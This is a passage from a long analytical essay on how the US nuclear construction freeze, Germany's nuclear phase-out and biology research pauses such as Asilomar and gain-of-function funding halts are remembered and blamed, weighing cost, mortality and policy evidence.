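Much of the rest came from how companies built the plants. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Companies also expected later plants of the same design to cost less than the first, but they cost more.

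These figures do not cleanly separate regulation from bad management. If a regulator demands a change to a half-built plant, engineers must redraw it while workers wait, and the cost is recorded as engineering and labour. But Koomey and Hultman note that companies had begun some reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, which would have caused expensive changes under any regulator. They also accept that the NRC may have gone too far in places after the accident. Where a rule prevented a real danger, its cost was part of building a safe reactor, and critics can't fairly count all of it as waste.

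China's experience makes it harder to blame the American halt on strict regulation in general. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that China has kept construction costs under control, and they recommend that other countries strengthen their regulations as well as their domestic suppliers. Builders can plan around strict rules if the rules stay the same.

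### How many lives would more reactors have saved?

Coal smoke has killed far more people than nuclear power, so critics of the freeze can count the deaths that more reactors might have prevented. The study they cite most often, *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013), measured how many lives existing reactors had saved. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) does estimate the effect of reactors that nobody built, using cost data that Lovering and her colleagues collected.

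| Study | Imagined alternative | What nuclear power replaces | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharecha and Hansen | No nuclear power anywhere, 1971–2009 | About 95% coal, 5% gas | Existing reactors saved 1.84 million lives |
| Lang | Early growth in world nuclear capacity continues to 2015 | Coal, and in the faster scenario gas too | Up to 9.5 million lives lost |
| Makarin and colleagues | Growth before Chernobyl continues | Whatever polluted the air near new plants in 2001–2020 | 318 million years of life lost worldwide, 141 million of them American |
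| Poberejsky and Gex | No Three Mile Island accident | Nearly all American coal and gas power | 2.3 million American lives lost |

Lang's highest figure requires reactor construction to keep accelerating for forty years. In his slower scenario, the world keeps adding 30 gigawatts a year, as it did in the mid-1980s, and avoids about 4.1 million deaths. Lang assumes that coal kills 60 people per terawatt-hour, which is enough electricity to supply about 95,000 American homes for a year. Kharecha and Hansen use 28.67 deaths per terawatt-hour, and their rate would reduce the deaths avoided to 2.0 million. Lang also projects that American reactors would have cost $349 per kilowatt by 2015, far less than a gas-fired power station. He says he did not study why costs stopped falling, so his figures cannot show that protesters or regulators caused the deaths.

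Makarin and colleagues estimate how many years of life a nuclear plant saves by making the air cleaner, then multiply this by the number of missing reactors. But American plants averaged about 1.6 reactors each, so correcting for that alone might reduce the estimate from 141 million years of life to about 86 million. The researchers warn readers not to take the estimate literally, and they could not put a value on the accidents that having fewer reactors may have prevented.

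Poberejsky and Gex compare the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and conclude that, without the accident, it would have had about 200 more reactors, and that reactors would have become about three times as powerful. An average American reactor produces about 1 gigawatt, so this implies reactors nearly twice as powerful as any that exists.

All these results depend heavily on what the reactors would have replaced. Suppose that American utilities had finished 100 of the reactors they cancelled, each of 1 gigawatt, and had run them at 70% of full output for 30 years. They would have produced about 18,400 terawatt-hours. Kharecha and Hansen put deaths per terawatt-hour at 28.67 for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power, which gives these totals:

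| What the reactors would have replaced | Net deaths avoided |
|---|---|
| All coal | 526,000 |
| Half coal, half gas | 288,000 |
| Half energy saving, a quarter coal, a quarter gas | 143,000 |
| All gas | 51,000 |
| All energy saving | None, and about 1,400 deaths from nuclear power |

In the last case, people would have used less electricity without the reactors, so the reactors would have displaced no smoke. Even the figure for coal could be four times too high or too low, because researchers are that unsure how many people coal smoke kills.

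It is reasonable to assume that new reactors would have replaced coal in the 1980s because, as Kharecha and Hansen point out, gas plants suitable for running around the clock became available only in the early 1990s. Surplus capacity doesn't rule out a benefit, because a finished reactor is cheap to run and would have let a utility burn less coal. From the 1990s onwards, reactors are more likely to have replaced gas, and the number of lives saved by each reactor falls by about nine-tenths. If utilities could have finished 100 more reactors, the freeze may well have caused some hundreds of thousands of American deaths. But many of those reactors had become too expensive or unnecessary for their owners, so someone would have had to pay for them anyway.

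People lost real benefits, even if no regulator or protester was mainly responsible for the loss. If the government had taxed coal smoke for the harm it did, reactors would have looked cheaper by comparison, and utilities might have cancelled fewer of their reactor orders.

### From blame to policy

Trump's order combines the lost-benefits and rivals-gained stories. He wrote that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of its caution, including pollution from other kinds of power station, and he promised American dominance of the world nuclear market. As evidence, he wrote that 133 reactors authorised by 1978 were completed, compared with only two authorised since. The comparison leaves out that utilities had stopped ordering reactors and later left ten licensed ones unbuilt.

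The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It also requires the agency to cut staff and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. In 2021 the NRC had rejected requests to drop that assumption. The wider complaint about the agency has support in both parties. Congress had already told it not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily, in a 2024 law that President Biden signed. Trump wants to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He also wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030, according to the National Law Review's *White House Publishes Executive Orders Aimed at Accelerating Nuclear Energy*.

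In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, and in October his administration announced a partnership with the owners of the reactor maker Westinghouse to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. In December the NRC finished its safety review of a new type of reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months. The company behind it, TerraPower, had applied more than a year before the order, so at most part of the credit belongs to the order.

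The NRC's deadline for finishing its new rules was 23 November 2026. If a company applied the next day, the NRC could take until May 2028 to decide, and Vogtle's first new reactor took ten years to build after that stage. Most of Vogtle's overrun came after the NRC had approved construction, so faster licensing would not have prevented it. The order also restricts the changes the NRC can demand once building has begun, which might have helped more. If companies start ten large reactors by 2030, Trump's supporters will probably say that the NRC was the obstacle all along. Testing that claim would require separating the effect of the new rules from the effect of the government's money.

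## How did Germany's nuclear exit come to be called a mistake?

Germany ended nuclear power by votes in parliament, so anyone can look up who supported the exit. This has not simplified the argument over blame, because most of the parties now blaming one another voted for the exit in 2011, and the chancellor who calls it a serious mistake leads the party that governed at the time.

### How Germany left nuclear power twice

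In 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government that wanted to end nuclear power, and in June 2000 it reached a deal with the utilities. The deal ruled out new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Parliament made the deal law in 2002. Under that law, the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s.

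The companies had consented, but the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, a smaller pro-business party, both then in opposition, voted against the law. When they later governed together under Angela Merkel, they undid it in autumn 2010 by giving the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel imposed a three-month moratorium, suspending the extension and taking the oldest reactors offline. On 30 June the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted for a phase-out that would close every reactor by the end of 2022. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011) records 513 votes for, 79 against and 8 abstentions. Both governing parties voted for the exit with the Social Democrats and the Greens, according to *Bundestag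 beschließt Atomausstieg* by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted an earlier exit. Norbert Röttgen, the Christian Democrat environment minister, called the exit "a shared national project", according to Business Daily's *German parliament approves nuclear shutdown*.

Eight reactors never restarted, and six more had closed by the end of 2021. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and cut off most of Germany's gas. The government, by now a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, at first refused to keep the last three reactors open. In October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled his quarrelling ministers and let them run until 15 April 2023, when they closed.

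Changing course twice also cost money. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion, partly for investments they had made while relying on the 2010 extension.

### When opinion turned

Pollsters asked different questions over the years, so the table below is a guide only to the broad movement in opinion. The European Commission commissioned the first two surveys, and GlobeScan carried out the third for the BBC. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) cites the fourth. The broadcaster ARD commissioned the next two, and the price-comparison site Verivox the last.

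| Year | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Nuclear power in general | 38% for, 59% against |
| 2008 | Nuclear power in general | 46% for, 47% against |
| 2011, after Fukushima | Building new reactors | 90% against |
| 2015 | The exit | More than 81% for |
| August 2022 | The last three reactors | 15% close on time, 41% run some months longer, 41% run long term |
| April 2023 | The exit | 34% right, 59% wrong |
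| 2025 | Returning to nuclear power | 55% for, 36% against |

Germans had been warming to nuclear power before Fukushima, though in 2010 most polls still found more people against Merkel's extension of reactor lifetimes than for it. By the summer of 2022, when people feared a gas shortage that winter, the exit no longer had majority support. In a poll for *Der Spiegel* that August, 67% wanted the last reactors to run for another five years, but only 41% wanted new ones.

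Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026) reported in October that 88% of Germans wanted to depend less on imported energy. Supporters of nuclear power can cite this figure, but so can opponents, since Germany would have to import uranium.

### What replaced the reactors

Opinion of the exit depended on energy prices and supply, but the largest harm that researchers have found is deaths from air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a computer model on hourly records to predict how much electricity each power station would produce, given demand, weather and fuel prices. They then ran the model with and without the closures, and used each station's emission rates to estimate how much pollution and how many deaths the closures caused.

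| Outcome | Average yearly effect of the closures |
|---|---|
| Nuclear output | −53.2 terawatt-hours |
| Hard coal output | +28.5 terawatt-hours |
| Net electricity imports | +10.2 terawatt-hours |
| Gas output | +8.3 terawatt-hours |
| Carbon dioxide | +36.3 million tonnes (13%) |
| Wholesale electricity price | +3.9% |
| Deaths from air pollution | More than 1,100 |

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha valued each death at $7.9 million and put the total cost of the exit at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths. When they instead used data from monitoring stations near the power plants to estimate pollution, the cost of the deaths halved, which implies about 540 deaths a year. In the published version (2022), they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

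The main objection to such figures is that Germany might have built fewer wind and solar farms if it had kept its reactors. After Fukushima, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that this required about 30 more terawatt-hours a year by 2017, and they treat that as the most the exit could have added. If this extra output grew steadily, it would have averaged about 17 terawatt-hours a year, replacing only a third of what the closed reactors would have produced. Claudia Kemfert, a prominent defender of the exit, co-wrote a 2012 forecast that fossil fuels would fill most of the gap.

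The exit did remove the risk of an accident at the closed reactors, and a rough calculation shows how high that risk would have to be to justify the cost. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates of $330 billion to $750 billion for the damage from Fukushima. At $750 billion, a cost of $12 billion a year is worth paying if it prevents one such accident every 63 years. Eight reactors stood idle for most of the period, so this equals one accident per 500 years of reactor operation. At the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, it is about one per 1,800 years. The world's reactors have had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of operation, or one per 10,000. Safety alone therefore justifies the closures only if German reactors were at least five times as dangerous as the average, or if an accident in such a crowded country would have done five times as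 much damage.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, attributes 24,000 deaths to the exit. Fifteen years at 1,100 deaths a year would give 16,500. More reactors closed after 2017, which would raise the number, but Germany was burning less coal by then. In 2023 and 2024 its coal power stations produced less than they had for decades, while imports rose. The later closures therefore probably caused fewer deaths per reactor than those of 2011, and WePlanet's total looks high, though not absurd.

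### The Germany that kept building

In 2024 Jan Emblemsvåg, a Norwegian engineering professor, asked what would have happened if Germany had never planned an exit. He compared German spending on renewable electricity from 2002 to 2022 with the cost of two alternatives. By his estimate, Germany would have saved €600 billion by just keeping its reactors, and €332 billion by keeping them and building more. The second figure was widely repeated, and the Spanish nuclear industry group Foro Nuclear used it in the headline *Nuclear energy could have saved Germany €332 Billion, according to research* (2024).

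In *Critical response to the scientific article*, Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues replied that Emblemsvåg had counted the same money twice. He added €309 billion in subsidies to the €387 billion that owners had spent on wind farms, solar panels and other plants, although the subsidies paid the owners back. They compared this to a student who buys a car for €300 a month, with the parents paying €200 of it. Emblemsvåg's method would put the cost of the car at €500 a month. The critics work at the Fraunhofer research institutes, one of which develops solar technology, but anyone can check their point against his description of his method.

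Without any of the €309 billion, keeping the old reactors would have saved about €290 billion, and keeping them and building new ones would have saved only €23 billion. Even these figures understate the cost of nuclear power, because Emblemsvåg left out the interest on construction loans. Wietschel and colleagues add that a fair comparison would include the whole energy system, and that his figure for wind power investment in 2002 looks about four times too high.

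Recent European projects also make the building scenario look optimistic. Finland began building its Olkiluoto 3 reactor in 2005, and it entered regular service on 16 April 2023, the day after Germany's last reactors closed. A German programme begun in 2002 might have gone better, but it would have saved money only if it had gone much better.

Defenders of the exit often point instead to renewables, which supplied less than a fifth of German electricity in 2010 and more than 60% in 2024. This growth shows that Germany could replace its reactors, which many people had doubted, but a wind farm that replaces a reactor cannot also replace a coal plant. The growth of renewables justifies the exit only if the exit caused much of it. The Greens claim a different benefit in their findings for a parliamentary inquiry, published by the Grüne Bundestagsfraktion. They say that a definite end to nuclear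 power gave planners certainty, especially in the search for a place to bury the waste.

### What France can and cannot show

Critics of the exit compare Germany with France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and emits roughly a tenth as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as Germany. The two countries are neighbours of similar wealth and trade power in the same market.

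But France built most of its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, when it had little coal or gas of its own and the state owned the company that built them. Its one new reactor this century, Flamanville 3, joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the planned cost. France is therefore good evidence that Germany could have kept its old reactors cheaply, but not that it could have built new ones cheaply.

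The comparison also looks worse in 2022, the year whose events did most to turn Germans against the exit. French engineers found cracks in reactor pipes, about half the fleet was out of service at times, and France became a net importer of electricity for the first time in more than forty years. Some of those imports came from Germany. *Understanding the European energy crisis through structural causal models* (2025) estimates that another 10 gigawatts of working reactors would have cut the average French electricity price that year by about €31 per megawatt-hour, or 11%. Germany's last three reactors had a capacity of about 4 gigawatts. Scaling the French result down to that capacity suggests they lowered German prices by 4% or 5% in an extreme year, though the German market differs from the French one.

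German wholesale electricity prices fell from an average of about €235 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to about €80 in 2024, after the last reactors had closed. They fell because gas became cheaper, and would probably have fallen a little further if the reactors had stayed open. Critics who blame the exit for expensive power are right that it pushed prices up, but the price of gas had a much larger effect.

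### Dividing the blame

In 2024 the magazine *Cicero* obtained government papers on the decision not to extend the lives of the last reactors, and the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, demanded an inquiry. The inquiry examined the choices of 2022, when Greens ran the ministries for the economy and the environment, but not the vote of 2011, when the Christian Democrats ran the government.

The committee reported in February 2025, days before a general election, and could not agree on any findings. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (2025) contains five separate verdicts, one from each party, and recommends only that the Bundestag take note of them. Bayern Innovativ's *Nuclear phase-out* (2025) summarises the verdicts. The Christian Democrats found that Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, had never considered an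 extension with an open mind. The Free Democrats, who had been part of the government, found that it had misled the public. The far-right AfD, founded two years after the 2011 vote, blamed ideology. The Greens and the Social Democrats found that the exit had been right.

The Social Democrats' chapter is the most informative because in it they concede errors by a government their own party led. In March 2022 the two ministries advised against an extension, saying the reactors could run through the winter only if they produced less in the summer. They were wrong, because the reactors had more usable fuel left than the ministries assumed, and a proper check would have shown it. The Social Democrats also call one of the ministries' legal arguments "creative to questionable", though it concerned reactors that had already closed.

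Other evidence in the chapter supports the ministries' position. New fuel would have taken at least 12 to 15 months to arrive. The reactors had also been due for a full safety review in 2019, which the law waived because they were about to close. According to the Social Democrats, the experts who testified agreed that a short extension had only marginal effects on prices and emissions. This is consistent with the larger losses that Jarvis and colleagues found, because those losses came from closing ten reactors over several years, while the extension covered three reactors for a few months.

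Politicians have since continued to single out decisions that others made. NEI Magazine's *Germany rethinks nuclear phaseout* reports that Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in May 2025, called the exit a "serious strategic mistake" in a speech to business leaders. Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports that in March 2026 he said "preceding German governments" had decided it. Merz was not in parliament in 2011 and did not vote on the exit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had also just used the words "strategic mistake", and she had been a minister in the cabinet that decided on the exit.

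Jürgen Trittin, the Green environment minister who negotiated the first exit, once promised that the switch to renewables would cost a household no more than a scoop of ice cream a month. Trittin now blames the high bills on the Merkel years, Herrmann (2026) reports in *Jürgen Trittin*. Habeck has moved furthest. He said in a podcast that reactors left running could have supplied extra power cheaply, according to the news article *Robert Habeck*.

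### Popular, or merely irreversible?

Merz regrets the exit but calls it irreversible, so he proposes no change in policy. In 2026 the AfD proposed that Germany stop dismantling nine reactors and have experts study how to restart them. According to the Bundestag, the Christian Democrats joined the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left in voting against the proposal in committee.

The utilities agree with Merz. E.ON, RWE and EnBW, which ran the last three reactors, have repeatedly said they do not want them back, and EnBW said in 2024 that its dismantling was practically irreversible. The reactors' staff have retired or moved on, and workers have begun removing equipment. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, one of the sites on the AfD's list. The companies may also have had less to lose from the exit than it seemed. Jarvis and colleagues estimate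 that the closures cut nuclear plants' operating profits by $1.6 billion a year but raised coal plants' profits by about $0.7 billion, and the same firms owned many of the coal plants.

Some engineers dispute that the exit is irreversible. In June 2026 former plant managers wrote to Merz that the last three reactors could still return to service, according to Vesti.az's *Немецкие атомщики призвали Мерца вернуть в строй закрытые АЭС*. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary published the same month, discusses a study according to which reactors could restart within four years, and argues that restarts would cost more than they were worth. The exit is thus called "irreversible" partly because no owner wants to pay for a restart. The word also lets Merz criticise the exit without having to spend money or break up his coalition with the Social Democrats, since a paper by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion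 calls a return to nuclear power an expensive wrong turn.

Other countries that decided to give up nuclear power have changed their minds more easily where reactors were still running.

| Country | Decision against nuclear power | Change of course | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Law of 2003 | Parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025 | Two may run until 2035; five have closed |
| Sweden | Referendum of 1980 | Parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010 and more from 2024 | Six run; six have closed |
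| Switzerland | Voters banned new reactors in 2017 | The government proposed lifting the ban in 2024 | Four remain |
| Italy | Referendum of 1987 | Governments sought a return from 2008 and again from 2025 | None since 1990 |
| Taiwan | Government plan of 2016 | Most voters in a 2025 referendum favoured a restart, but turnout was too low | The last closed in May 2025 |

Opinion is moving the same way in Switzerland, where SRF's *Atomkraft* reports growing acceptance of new reactors. By 2008, Silvio Berlusconi's government was calling Italy's nuclear exit a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. It planned new reactors, but about 94% of referendum voters rejected them in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. None of the reactors that these five countries closed for good has restarted yet. Taiwan may be the first to restart one, since its state power company is preparing to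 reopen the plant that closed in 2025.

Germany's first nuclear exit lasted eight years. The opposition had never accepted it, and nearly all the reactors were still running when that opposition took power. The second exit lasted through its first decade because it was popular and every large party had voted for it. By August 2022, only 15% of the public wanted to close the last reactors on time, yet the exit went ahead after a delay of three and a half months. Operators had already let staff go and ordered no new fuel, and regulators had skipped the safety review, because everyone expected the reactors to close. The exit's earlier popularity had given people the confidence to make these preparations, which made it hard to reverse well before anyone began dismantling the last reactors.

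## How have biologists' pauses on their own research been remembered?

Research in biology has been paused several times, and people remember those pauses in nearly opposite ways. One became a model of responsible science, while another now comes up in accusations about who caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

| What stopped | When | Who stopped it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists, voluntarily | Research resumed under graded rules |
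| Some bird flu experiments | January 2012 to January 2013 | Scientists, voluntarily | Research resumed, and new American funding rules came a month later |
| Research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | The US government, by withholding money | Research resumed under case-by-case review |
| A wider class of research on pathogens | From May 2025 | The US government, by withholding money | A funding ban for some of it and review for the rest |

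### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, postponed one of his own experiments after colleagues objected to it, and later chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on the subject.

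In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until the dangers were better understood. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists therefore knew from the start roughly when they would discuss resuming. As far as anyone knows, scientists did put off the experiments as the letter requested.

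The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). After four days of argument, most participants agreed that research should resume with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose, and that a few kinds of experiment should stay off limits. In June 1976, NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines that bound the researchers it funded.

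Scientists then investigated whether the danger was real. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and NIH-supported tests suggested the same. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

An industry grew up at the same time. Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded Genentech in April 1976. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria using Genentech's technique. Recombinant DNA also led to genetically modified crops, which Europe later halted.

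### Success without a disaster averted

Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* reports that people at first considered the conference a great success, and even the gold standard for scientists regulating themselves. Admirers praise the researchers for raising the alarm before anyone was harmed, stopping work that could have made their careers, and agreeing in front of journalists on how to resume it. Few of them claim that the moratorium averted an epidemic.

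It also helped that the moratorium held up only two kinds of experiment, for seven months, so it could be worth having even if the danger proved slight. The guidelines that followed hindered researchers more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin had to fly to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a laboratory secure enough to satisfy the rules, and their work there failed. Genentech and its partners made insulin first, using synthetic DNA, which the rules treated more leniently. Any estimate of how much caution held back research should therefore include the years of strict guidelines as well as the pause.

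### The case against Asilomar

Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter that asked for the moratorium. At Asilomar he argued for lifting it, and he spent years afterwards telling people that the pause had been an overreaction to an imaginary danger. He was largely right about most of the experiments, but scientists became confident of this partly through tests and reviews done after 1974, so it does not show that the original request was unreasonable.

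Watson also thought that the scientists had frightened the public and invited regulation. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium, which lasted about half a year, on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. Congress debated several bills to control the research. According to Harvard International Review, many participants in Asilomar believed instead that without their agreement Congress would have passed what one of them called "heavy legislation". The bills failed, but that does not settle who was right, because by then scientists were lobbying against them and had new evidence that the risk was low.

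The participants' fear of legislation gives critics a reason to doubt their motives. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that concern about dangers had prompted the meeting, but that most participants were stirred by the prospect of doing the research. Even if they restrained themselves partly out of self-interest, the conference seems to have made laboratories safer.

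Other critics object to what the organisers left out. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that they excluded possible abuses of the research and larger ethical issues, such as altering human genes. He wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, republished his words for the anniversary. Scientists decided what counted as a risk, without a public vote, and limited it to laboratory accidents.

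That choice left out biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building Biopreparat, a secret network that went on to use genetic engineering in its weapons work. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and took effect a month after the meeting. Other governments learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A voluntary agreement among academics could not have stopped a secret state programme, and no one at Asilomar could have checked for one. The programme contradicts the claim that Asilomar made genetic engineering safe, but not the more modest claim that the conference made ordinary laboratories more careful.

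### Asilomar at fifty

In February 2025 scientists, historians and others met at Asilomar again to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. This time the organisers included biological weapons, under one of five themes. Two attendees wrote in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2025) that participants' interests were too varied for a single debate like the one in 1975. The original organisers had reached agreement in four days partly by keeping the subject narrow.

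*Taking responsibility*, an essay for the anniversary, accepts that people treat the meeting as a "near-mythic" precedent but argues that it set a bad one. When scientists govern themselves, it argues, the public may accept this for a while and leave them free to work, but eventually reacts with distrust. The biologist Matthew Cobb gave his anniversary essay in *Nature* a harsher title, *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025).

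In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines it had introduced nearly fifty years earlier. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover all kinds of biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research. The draft keeps the principle from 1975 that oversight should increase with the risk.

### From bird flu to a federal pause

The second set of pauses began after two research teams reported in 2011 that they had made bird flu viruses able to spread between mammals. The teams wanted to learn which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials, but others feared an accident or misuse. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how a federal advisory board first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed, then had to choose between publishing them in full and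 not at all. The papers appeared in 2012.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause on such experiments. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited a year. When they ended the pause in January 2013, they said work should restart only in countries that had decided on rules for it. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government published new policies the next month.

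People came to call this work gain-of-function research, a loose term that can cover any experiment that gives an organism a new ability. Most such experiments are harmless, and the dispute is about the few that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The physician Céline Gounder counts six changes to the official definition in thirteen years (*Fauci hearing fact-check*, 2026).

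On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped funding research that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It exempted work on naturally occurring viruses and let agency heads allow exceptions. NIH sent 18 letters telling researchers at 14 universities to stop. Years later the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, could not establish which projects had paused.

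The funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process for the riskiest proposals. Over the next seven and a half years, only four projects went to the department for review. Reviewers had three modified, and the fourth received no funding. The low number could mean that such projects were very rare or that the definition failed to cover them. In January 2023 the government's own biosecurity advisers called the definitions "too narrow".

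### Blame before an answer

No one has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. PBS's *Watch live Senate panel questions Fauci on diary entries about COVID-19 origins* reports that many scientists think the virus passed from animals to people and was first noticed at a market in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first known cases. Others suspect an accident at a laboratory in the city. By early 2025, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin and several other American intelligence agencies leaned towards a natural one, most of them with low confidence. The Trump administration now says the evidence points to a laboratory, but CIDRAP's *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment during congressional hearing* reports that there is still no conclusive evidence of a leak.

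Politicians assigned blame without waiting for an answer. Money from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH that Anthony Fauci directed, had reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By July 2021 Fauci and Senator Rand Paul were arguing in Congress over whether the money had paid for gain-of-function research, a dispute that Roll Call's *Experts weigh in on risky Wuhan study that Fauci, Paul debated* (2021) examined. In 2024 the Biden administration drew up stricter rules, which Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan studies.

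In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for gain-of-function research and implied that such research could have caused the pandemic, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The White House went further, referring to laboratory incidents "such as those that likely caused COVID-19", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Trump signs order ending federal funding for gain-of-function research*.

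Paul, by then chairman of a Senate committee, summoned Fauci to a hearing in July 2026. Paul said the decision to fund research in Wuhan would probably be remembered as one of the worst in public health (Paul, 2026, *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*). Fauci denies that his institute funded research that caused the pandemic. At the hearing he refused to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. PBS notes that in 2024 a Republican-led House panel found no evidence linking him to wrongdoing.

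Both sides can quote what Fauci wrote about the bird flu pause in 2012. He said the benefits of the experiments outweighed the risks, even while discussing the possibility that an infected scientist might start a pandemic. Paul cites only this passage, but Gounder points out that in the same article Fauci praised the researchers for pausing and supported continuing the pause until they had settled the policy questions.

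### Would a longer pause have prevented the pandemic?

In his opening statement, Paul blamed the people who funded the research and did not mention the 2014 pause or its end. Others tell a story in which the pause was lifted too soon. According to a 2026 post on the blog Israel Against Terror, President Obama stopped the research, it revived in 2017 under Fauci's leadership, and people believe it led to a leak in Wuhan that may have started the pandemic.

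This story is true only if the virus came from research, the American pause would have stopped that kind of research, and the Wuhan laboratory would have been unable or unwilling to do it otherwise. People can think a laboratory leak is likely and still doubt the other two conditions.

The main problem with the story is that the work continued during the pause, so lifting the pause in December 2017 cannot have restarted it. The American grant began in 2014 and ran throughout the pause. The experiments that Paul and Fauci argued about in 2021 were published in 2017, while the pause was in force, Roll Call notes. NIH officials had asked in 2016 whether part of the project fell under the pause, and decided that it did not.

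It is also unclear whether the laboratory depended on American money. The grant went to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed $598,611 of it, or about 16%, to the Wuhan institute over five years. The Chinese government also paid for research there and did not have to observe an American pause. HealthDay's *Scientists defend Fauci's pandemic work as Senate hearing turns bitter* (2026) reports that NIH has said the viruses studied with its money were different from the one that caused COVID-19.

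Paul answers part of this by pointing to a 2018 proposal by EcoHealth, the Wuhan institute and American collaborators to give coronaviruses a feature that scientists later found in the pandemic virus. An American defence agency turned the proposal down. Paul regards the match as either an extraordinary coincidence or a smoking gun. It is a reason to take a laboratory origin seriously, but no one has shown that anybody did the work. If the Wuhan institute did it without American funding, an American funding pause would not have prevented it.

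A stronger criticism is that the pause covered too little. Officials read its terms narrowly, and NIH relied on EcoHealth to supervise its Chinese partner, the Wuhan institute. When the institute stopped supplying documents after the outbreak, NIH had no way to compel it. A broader pause with stricter supervision would at least have kept American money out of the disputed experiments, though whether it would have saved any lives depends on how the pandemic began. This criticism blames the people who drew up and applied the pause in 2014 rather than those who ended it in 2017.

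### The pause that began in 2025

Trump's order came one day before the Biden administration's rules were due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for those rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but the rules never applied to any grant. The order called for a replacement within 120 days, by 2 September 2025, and the government missed that deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing it.

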